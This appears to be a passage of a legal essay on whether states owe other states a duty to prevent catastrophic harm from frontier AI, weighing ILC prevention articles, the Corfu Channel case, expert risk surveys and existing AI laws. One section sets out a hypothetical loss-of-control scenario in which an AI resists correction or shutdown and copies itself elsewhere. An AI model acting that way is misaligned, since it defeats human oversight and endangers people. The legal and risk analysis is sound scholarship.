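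The neighbouring state can answer that the Commission wrote of a "policy decision" and gave "belligerent use" as its example. Governments make policy and wage war, and other rules of international law already restrict when they may use force, whereas a lone criminal has no policy in this sense. States have also long had duties to restrain private persons. The Commission quoted, with apparent approval, the American definition of due diligence in the *Alabama* arbitration, which included deterring "designing men" from committing acts of war from neutral soil. The Trail Smelter tribunal quoted a scholar's statement that a state must protect other states against "injurious acts by individuals from within its jurisdiction".

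These authorities show that a private person's choice does not always release a state from responsibility. They do not show that the prevention articles apply, because they concern a state's general duties and the care it must take, not the physical link in Article 1. The neighbour's reading of "policy decision" is plausible, but even on that reading the consequences must flow from the physical quality of the activity, and an epidemic does not flow from any physical quality of a language model. The articles therefore probably do not require the company's home state to treat the model as hazardous on this ground.

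The Commission's articles may still apply to a laboratory where someone grows a dangerous pathogen with the help of an AI model. Growing a pathogen is a physical activity, and the pathogen could leak without anyone deciding to release it. The duty to prevent harm would then fall on the state where the laboratory stands, which may not be the state where the company runs the model. The first state would have to try to identify such laboratories, but it might have no power over the company whose model made them easier to set up.

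The neighbour's argument is stronger when a criminal orders an AI system to attack a foreign grid than it is for the pathogen, because the dangerous capacity lies in the activity itself. The criminal supplies an instruction, and the system running in the data centre carries out the attack. Similarly, an arsonist at the weapons depot would supply only a match, and the harm would still come from the explosive properties of what the state allowed someone to store. However, the Commission did not settle the arsonist's case either, because it spoke of "misadventure", which suggests accidents. If a government gave the order, the order would be a policy decision, and the neighbour would rely on the rules against force and intervention instead.

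### The debate about due diligence in cyberspace

Governments and scholars have already argued over many of these points in discussing what a state must do about cyberattacks from its territory. Their arguments mostly concern customary law, which may be wider than Article 1. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, argue that the customary no-harm rule covers non-physical harm such as heavy financial losses and corrupted data. In their view, the Commission restricted its articles to physical harm only to keep the topic manageable. They also note that the Trail Smelter tribunal drew on precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners, not just pollution. They acknowledge that the ICJ stated the duty in an environmental case but do not think this limits it to the environment.

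Kreuzer agrees, and cites the Netherlands' statement that non-physical harm is relevant in cyberspace. Kreuzer also cites Germany, which would count some substantial software failures, but Germany was discussing violations of sovereignty, so its statement supports the point less directly. Oyarzábal has suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the principle of prevention as its more specific form in environmental law. A harm that fails the physical-consequences requirement could then still fall under the broader rule.

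States disagree more basically about whether any binding duty of due diligence applies to cyber operations. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but called this a voluntary norm. The UN's Open-Ended Working Group on digital security, which was open to all member states, reaffirmed in its 2025 final report that such norms are voluntary and non-binding. A similar duty could still exist under customary law, but the voluntary label makes it harder to infer one from states' support for the norm.

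Coco and de Souza Dias list Argentina, Israel and the United Kingdom as sceptical of the duty in 2021, along with New Zealand, whose position was less clear-cut. Kreuzer finds that states resisting the duty mainly worry that it would encourage excessive security measures and that some of them lack the capacity to comply. By contrast, the independent experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, considered the duty binding. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* reports that all EU member states and several others support a declaration on international law in cyberspace that addresses due diligence.

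States still disagree about the duty's legal status, the conduct it requires, the knowledge that triggers it and how serious the harm must be, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The disagreement directly affects claims about AI agents that break into computer systems, since an intrusion is a cyber operation whether a person or an agent carries it out. It has less bearing on an engineered epidemic, where the harm is plainly physical and the difficulty is the human choice involved.

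### The duty from the Corfu Channel case

A neighbouring state that cannot use the prevention articles can turn to the Corfu Channel duty, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. In that case, mines in Albanian waters had damaged British ships and killed people aboard. As the International Law Commission recounted in 1996, the Court held that Albania should have notified shipping of the minefield and warned the approaching warships. The explosions followed natural laws, but they also depended on someone's choice to lay the mines, and that choice did not excuse Albania.

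This duty avoids both obstacles that Article 1 creates for AI. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the acts it covers need not cause physical damage, and that it applies to private persons' acts even when those acts are not attributable to a state. If a government learns that someone in its territory is using a model to prepare an epidemic abroad, it cannot justify doing nothing by arguing that the misuser's decision breaks the physical chain. Coco and de Souza Dias also think that a state might breach the duty by failing to stop cyber operations that interfere with another state's ability to hold elections. The duty would not normally cover mass unemployment, because a state has no general right to be free from lawful foreign competition.

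UNIDIR derives two conditions from the case: the state must know of the potential harm, which is the main limit, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The Court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its waters. But it recognized that a victim often cannot obtain direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". A state injured by an AI system could use the same kind of evidence, such as earlier warnings to the government or repeated attacks from one data centre.

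Experts disagree about how much a government must do to find out about harmful digital activity. In 2021 the UN expert group said its voluntary norm applies when a state is aware of a wrongful act or has been notified of one in good faith, and it did not ask states to monitor all digital activity. Coco and de Souza Dias likewise find no duty to search actively for harmful acts, but they think a state must maintain the laws and institutions it needs to learn of them and respond. The *Tallinn Manual* limits the duty to operations that are under way or imminent. Coco and de Souza Dias reject that limit because they think a state that knows of a serious risk must act even if the attack is not yet imminent.

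The Corfu Channel duty is more useful against deliberate misuse, where the prevention articles are weakest, than for accidents, which those articles cover best. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, argues that the duty arises only if the harmful operation would have violated international law had a state carried it out. Kreuzer considers this too narrow, because the Court referred to other states' rights, not to internationally wrongful acts. A criminal's attack on a foreign grid would probably meet either test. But when an AI system escapes control and kills people, no one may be using the territory for acts contrary to another state's rights. A neighbouring state could argue that the company is doing so by continuing to run a system it knows is dangerous. That is a reasonable extension of the case, although the mines in Albanian waters were laid deliberately.

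The neighbour also loses the articles' system of authorization, assessment, notification and consultation before an activity begins, though the Corfu Channel duty may still require a warning. Coco and de Souza Dias add that a state breaches that duty only when the harmful act occurs, which is little help against an irreparable catastrophe. They also point out that the no-harm rule, unlike the Corfu Channel duty, covers a low probability of disastrous harm and may therefore demand more active vigilance. A government that knows only that a frontier model has a small chance of causing a disaster, and knows of no particular attack or attacker, could plausibly say that it has not knowingly allowed a harmful act.

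## Whether AI catastrophe meets the low-probability test

A government that hosts a frontier AI developer may know of no particular attack or defect, only that many experts think the technology could end in disaster. The low-probability clause may still apply, because it covers dangers that have not yet caused an accident. The argument that it covers frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

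1. An AI catastrophe would be disastrous harm, and it would reach other states.
2. Its probability is at least low, as opposed to very low.
3. A properly informed observer would recognize the risk.
4. States where companies develop frontier AI therefore owe other states the heightened care that very dangerous activities require.

The argument also depends on the physical-consequences requirement. An AI system that escapes control and kills people meets it more easily than a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so loss of control is the main case to test.

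### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

If an AI system killed a large part of humanity, the harm would clearly be disastrous and transboundary. But estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe often include other outcomes as well.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person would be as unable to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards. Even if nobody died, humanity would have lost control of its future, but it is doubtful whether that loss alone is harm to "persons, property or the environment".

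The best-known survey question combines the two outcomes, so its results overstate the probability of the harm that the prevention articles cover. The correction is probably modest. If takeovers without mass death accounted for half the probability, the relevant figure would halve, whereas experts' estimates differ by factors of thousands.

California has set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm, which the Commission never did. SB 53, its September 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious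 crime without meaningful human oversight. An earlier bill, SB 1047, set the threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

Researchers often use a much higher threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss.

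An accident that seriously injured 51 people would meet the definition in California's SB 53, but few lawyers would call it disastrous under Article 2(a). A million deaths would plainly qualify as disastrous. A loss of $100 billion might qualify if AI agents had wrecked power grids, but not if investors had panicked, because losses from a panic would have no physical link to the activity. SB 53 gives no figure for probability, so it does not help to decide how likely a catastrophe must be under Article 2(a).

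### What experts estimate

The largest set of estimates comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very large figures.

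According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, one of which was limited to the next hundred years. The median answer was 10% for one version and about 5% for the others. Researchers also rated the long-run effects of AI that could outperform humans at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

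In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from several countries to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For a scenario in which governments and companies add no new precautions, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

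Many of those 18, such as growing inequality, would fail the physical-consequences requirement. The most relevant category is AI with dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or goals that conflict with human ones. The panel's average estimate for this category was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval reflects uncertainty in that average and does not bound the true risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

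Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, which are low partly because the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates from specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, differ by a factor of about ten.

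The same paper put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they all learned from human writing and may be repeating a figure that is common in it.

### Christiano, Hinton and the sceptics

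Some of the most alarming estimates come from people who helped create the technology. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He reportedly put the risk at about 10% for the coming year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50% over three years if AI companies took no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). He had recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke as a private citizen in an interview that month.

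Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) gives no probability estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer. It reports his warning that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

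Other specialists think the danger is negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who believes it is effectively zero. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, said the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The legal scholar John McGinnis has argued that AI's benefits are certain, whereas "there is no consensus that we face existential risks from AI". Druzin and colleagues quote both objections and disagree with them.

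Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% prioritised existential risk. This is weaker support for the sceptics than it may seem, because the researchers were asked for their greatest worry, not for a probability. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already doing harm.

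### Comparing the estimates with a reactor

The table converts these figures into yearly averages so that they can be compared with the targets for nuclear reactors. This means assuming the risk is the same every year, which is unrealistic for a fast-changing technology but good enough for a rough comparison. The last column shows how each average compares with 1 in a million per reactor-year, the figure many nuclear regulators use for a large release of radioactivity.

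| Estimate | Outcome | Average per year | Compared with 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tournament figure, 0.01% (treated as covering ten years) | about 800 million deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| Median AI researcher in 2023, 5% over a century | extinction or permanent disempowerment | about 1 in 1,950 | about 500 times |
| Delphi panel, 21.5% over five years | catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | about 1 in 21 | almost 50,000 times |
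| Christiano, about 10% in the next year | AI takeover | 1 in 10 | 100,000 times |

If a 1-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release counts as "low", even the tournament figure is high enough to qualify, and the possible harm is far greater than from such a release. Any minimum probability that excluded these estimates would also exclude most reactors. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind the Delphi study, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that risks as high as the panel estimated would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

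Christiano's estimate of 10% a year and the Delphi panel's figure are both too high to call "low" in any ordinary sense. AI still meets the definition, because Article 2(a) also covers more probable harm. Frontier AI therefore falls within Article 2(a) whether one expects a takeover soon or sees a 5% chance of one over a century. It falls outside only if the probability is close to zero, as LeCun believes.

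An observer who cannot tell which experts are right has to give each view some weight. Suppose the observer is 90% confident that the risk is zero and gives a 10% chance to the median researcher's figure of 5% over a century. The overall risk is then 0.5% over a century, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. For the estimate to fall to 1 in a million a year, the observer would have to be 99.8% confident that the risk is zero.

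People who accept that advanced AI could be dangerous may still think it is a long way off. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 at 0.4%. If such a system had a 1-in-20 chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.02% over twenty years, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly can therefore still accept that the probability is low rather than very low.

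### Opinions without accident data

The main objection is that these numbers are not based on measurements. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so there are no accidents to count, and experts have no agreed model for calculating a probability. If the inputs are guesses, converting them into yearly averages and comparing them with reactor targets makes them look more precise than they are.

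There is good evidence that the estimates are unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date researchers gave for full automation moved by more than 69 years when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. It adds that experts have no track record on general AI by which to judge them. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey's questions encouraged respondents to take the idea of extinction seriously. The four versions of the question produced similar medians, but this only partly answers the criticism, because every version was about extinction or something like it.

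Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was about 50%, three times the researchers' mean, though the question was slightly different. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event. They may also be more likely to join a panel on AI risk, so the Delphi figures could be too high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also points out that many individual estimates give no time frame and use different definitions of doom.

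One reply is that figures for very rare disasters never come from simply counting accidents. At 1 in a million per reactor-year, the world's 400 or so reactors would average one large release about every 2,500 years, so nobody can check the figure by waiting. But nuclear engineers have long failure records for individual parts and a shared method for combining them, and AI forecasters have neither. That is a good reason to trust the forecasters' figures less, but not to assume that the true figure is zero.

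The precautionary principle provides another reply, since it applies when science is unsettled. Druzin and colleagues quote a representative of small island states who said in 1991, when the evidence on climate change was weaker than it is now, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The principle does not supply a measured probability, but it does prevent a government from treating the lack of one as proof of safety.

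As in the collider case, precaution still requires some account of how the disaster would happen. Druzin and colleagues set out the usual one:

1. Developers give a powerful system a goal that does not fully capture what people want.
2. The system works out that it can achieve the goal better if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable and acquires resources.
3. It therefore resists people who try to correct it or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to other computers.
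4. If it is more capable than its opponents, they fail, and people die because they are in its way or because it uses what they need to live.

Every step in this account is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues themselves accept that a system's self-improvement might bring diminishing returns and stop before the system became uncontrollable. But specialists have published the account and argued over it for years, and they can test parts of it, for example by checking whether a model tries to avoid being shut down. The account therefore meets the German court's test, and the danger is more than a bare possibility.

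The estimates are therefore poor evidence of the exact probability but good evidence that well-informed people consider the danger real, which is all Article 2(a) requires for a grade such as "low". They would be much less useful for deciding exactly how much a government should spend on prevention.

### What governments have acknowledged

An informed observer in late 2026 would know about these surveys and warnings, and that some leading researchers reject them. This disagreement does not defeat the third premise, because the observer need only appreciate that the harm is possible. A State of origin could still argue that its own officials had reasonably concluded that the danger was imaginary, but the main AI powers would find this difficult to argue given their governments' own statements.

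In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety. The declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". China's representative at the summit described AI technologies as "uncertain, unexplainable". In September 2023, the British deputy prime minister had told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

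Governments have received more specific expert advice since the declaration. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, prepared by a panel under Bengio with the backing of some thirty governments, described three views of loss of control in January 2025. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. This third view is very close to the reasoning behind the low-probability clause. The February 2026 edition judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously.

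Legislation is stronger evidence that a government knows of a danger than a summit statement is, because lawmakers impose costs on companies when they pass it. California's SB 53 lists a model escaping its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe. International law attributes the acts of a federation's component states to the federation, so the United States would struggle to claim that no one in its government knew of the danger.

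The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The term covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that trigger these duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address extinction, but its definition of systemic risk shows that EU lawmakers considered large-scale harm from such models foreseeable.

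None of these texts gives a probability, and a politician may call a danger "potential" without thinking it likely enough to trigger legal duties. Governments also change their policies, as when the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, saying it was removing barriers to innovation. That decision shows a preference for fewer rules, but it does not change what the government already knew. The texts make it hard for these states to deny that they knew of the danger, though they can still dispute how large it is.

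### The precautionary principle and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states' duties without relying on Article 2(a). They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and that human rights law requires states to protect life, including from private companies. In their view, the two together require states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

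They find support for this in decisions about other dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies as a result. In a case against Australia, the Committee considered harm from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and has applied its rules on such activities to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

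Under this route, the State owes its duty to individuals, including its own residents, whereas the prevention articles do not count deaths inside the State of origin as transboundary harm. A person can take a complaint to a human rights court, but the articles give no court compulsory jurisdiction. The threat to life also does not have to arise from an activity's physical consequences, so the argument covers a criminal who uses a model to make a pathogen. However, this route provides no system for notifying and consulting other governments before a project begins.

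Druzin and colleagues also set no threshold like the combined-effect test. They rely mainly on how large the harm could be and on expert alarm, and say only that the probability is generally agreed to be "non-zero". That standard is too weak by itself, because almost any imaginable disaster has a probability above zero. Expert surveys and the account of how control might fail make their case stronger than this description suggests.

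Druzin and colleagues' legal premises are also open to challenge. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general or customary rule, and some scholars apply the principle only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe, but acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to reverse it in the pulp mills case.

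Not all the human rights decisions support Druzin and colleagues either. When the police fail to protect someone from a killer, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate" risk to that person. In a 1997 case about the licence of a Swiss nuclear power station, it found that the neighbours had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues regard this approach as too restrictive and argue that later decisions have moved beyond it, but the neighbours in the Swiss case did fear an improbable disaster, and the court ruled against them.

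The right to life therefore usefully supplements the prevention articles but is not a safer substitute for them. It helps most where the articles are weak, in cases of deliberate misuse and for people in the developer's own country. The articles fit loss of control better, because Article 2(a) directly addresses improbable disasters.

### Prior authorization and the rules for frontier developers

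If frontier AI falls within the definition, Article 6 says the State of origin must require its permission before anyone carries on the activity. For an activity already under way, the State may decide whether work should stop while it considers the application. The International Law Commission assumed that a State that refused permission would stop the activity.

A developer may have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another. The country with the data centre would be a State of origin because the work takes place in its territory. Where more than one state has jurisdiction, the Commission expected each to comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly. The developer's home state would therefore still have duties if it had legal authority over the work, even though the servers were abroad.

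Current rules mostly require something less than authorization:

| Jurisdiction | What frontier developers must do | Permission before work begins |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | publish a safety framework, report on each new model and report serious incidents | no |
| European Union | notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | no, but the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |
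| China | complete a security assessment and file details of the algorithm for many public services | partly, before public release but not before training |
| United Kingdom | little by law; the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with companies | no |

China's system is the closest to prior authorization, but it applies to services that could influence public opinion, and officials designed it largely to control content. SB 1047 would have come closer to Article 6 on loss of control, because it required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully, though it did not require a licence.

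When these rules apply matters as much as how strict they are. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet a dangerous system might escape or cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that humans could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Article 6 would go further, because it applies as soon as someone carries on the hazardous activity, whether or not a product is for sale.

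A state could comply by requiring permission only for training or running models above a certain level of capability, without licensing every AI company. Permission could depend on tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the model against theft, and a reliable way to shut it down. Inspectors would need access to models that companies use internally. Because losing control of a model could endanger everyone, the state would also have to share its assessment with all other states, subject to the articles' exceptions for secrets.

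The Delphi study gives a rough idea of what such care might achieve. The experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. If every such catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the lowest qualifying financial loss, the measures would be worth about $10 billion over five years. Even if the experts had overstated the effect a hundredfold, the measures would be worth about $100 million. Spending that much on testing and inspection would be proportionate even for a government that largely distrusts the estimates.

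It is harder to say whether ordinary measures would be enough. The panel still saw a 12% chance of catastrophe with those measures in place, and Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Due diligence might require a government that accepted that judgment to refuse permission for the most capable systems until someone finds a better method, while a government that accepted the tournament forecasts could reasonably license the work under strict supervision.

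### The case from AI's benefits

McGinnis argues that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now to address existential risk, because regulation would delay certain benefits to reduce a speculative danger, and regulators will know more if they wait. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, similarly warn that a precautionary approach would limit innovation and slow economic and social progress. Delay could also lead to deaths, since AI may help doctors treat diseases sooner. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, has urged states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

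Article 10 makes such benefits relevant when states consult. On this point the case for AI is stronger than the case for a reactor, because a reactor's benefits go mainly to its host country, while a new medicine discovered with AI could save lives in every state exposed to the risk.

But benefits count for less if the same safeguards would preserve most of them. Tests and inspections might delay a powerful model by some months, and people could still use it later, whereas a permanent loss of control would end the benefits along with everything else. Waiting for better knowledge is sensible when early mistakes are survivable. McGinnis relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Druzin and colleagues note that even Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine. In those cases, he supports a large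 margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means.

Competition between states is a more serious difficulty for strict care. If one state slows its developers and another does not, the work may move to the less careful country, and the first state loses the benefits without removing the danger. Christiano's proposal reflects this concern by calling for AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, partly because China might otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving. A State of origin could fairly argue that a measure that only moves the risk elsewhere is not "appropriate" under Article 3.

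Rivals' recklessness does not excuse a state from measures that work without their participation, such as securing models against theft or testing them before internal use. For measures that work only if other states adopt them too, Article 4 requires the states concerned to cooperate in good faith and, as necessary, to seek help from international organizations. A state that cited its rivals' recklessness to justify doing nothing, but refused to negotiate common limits with them, would have a weak claim to due diligence.
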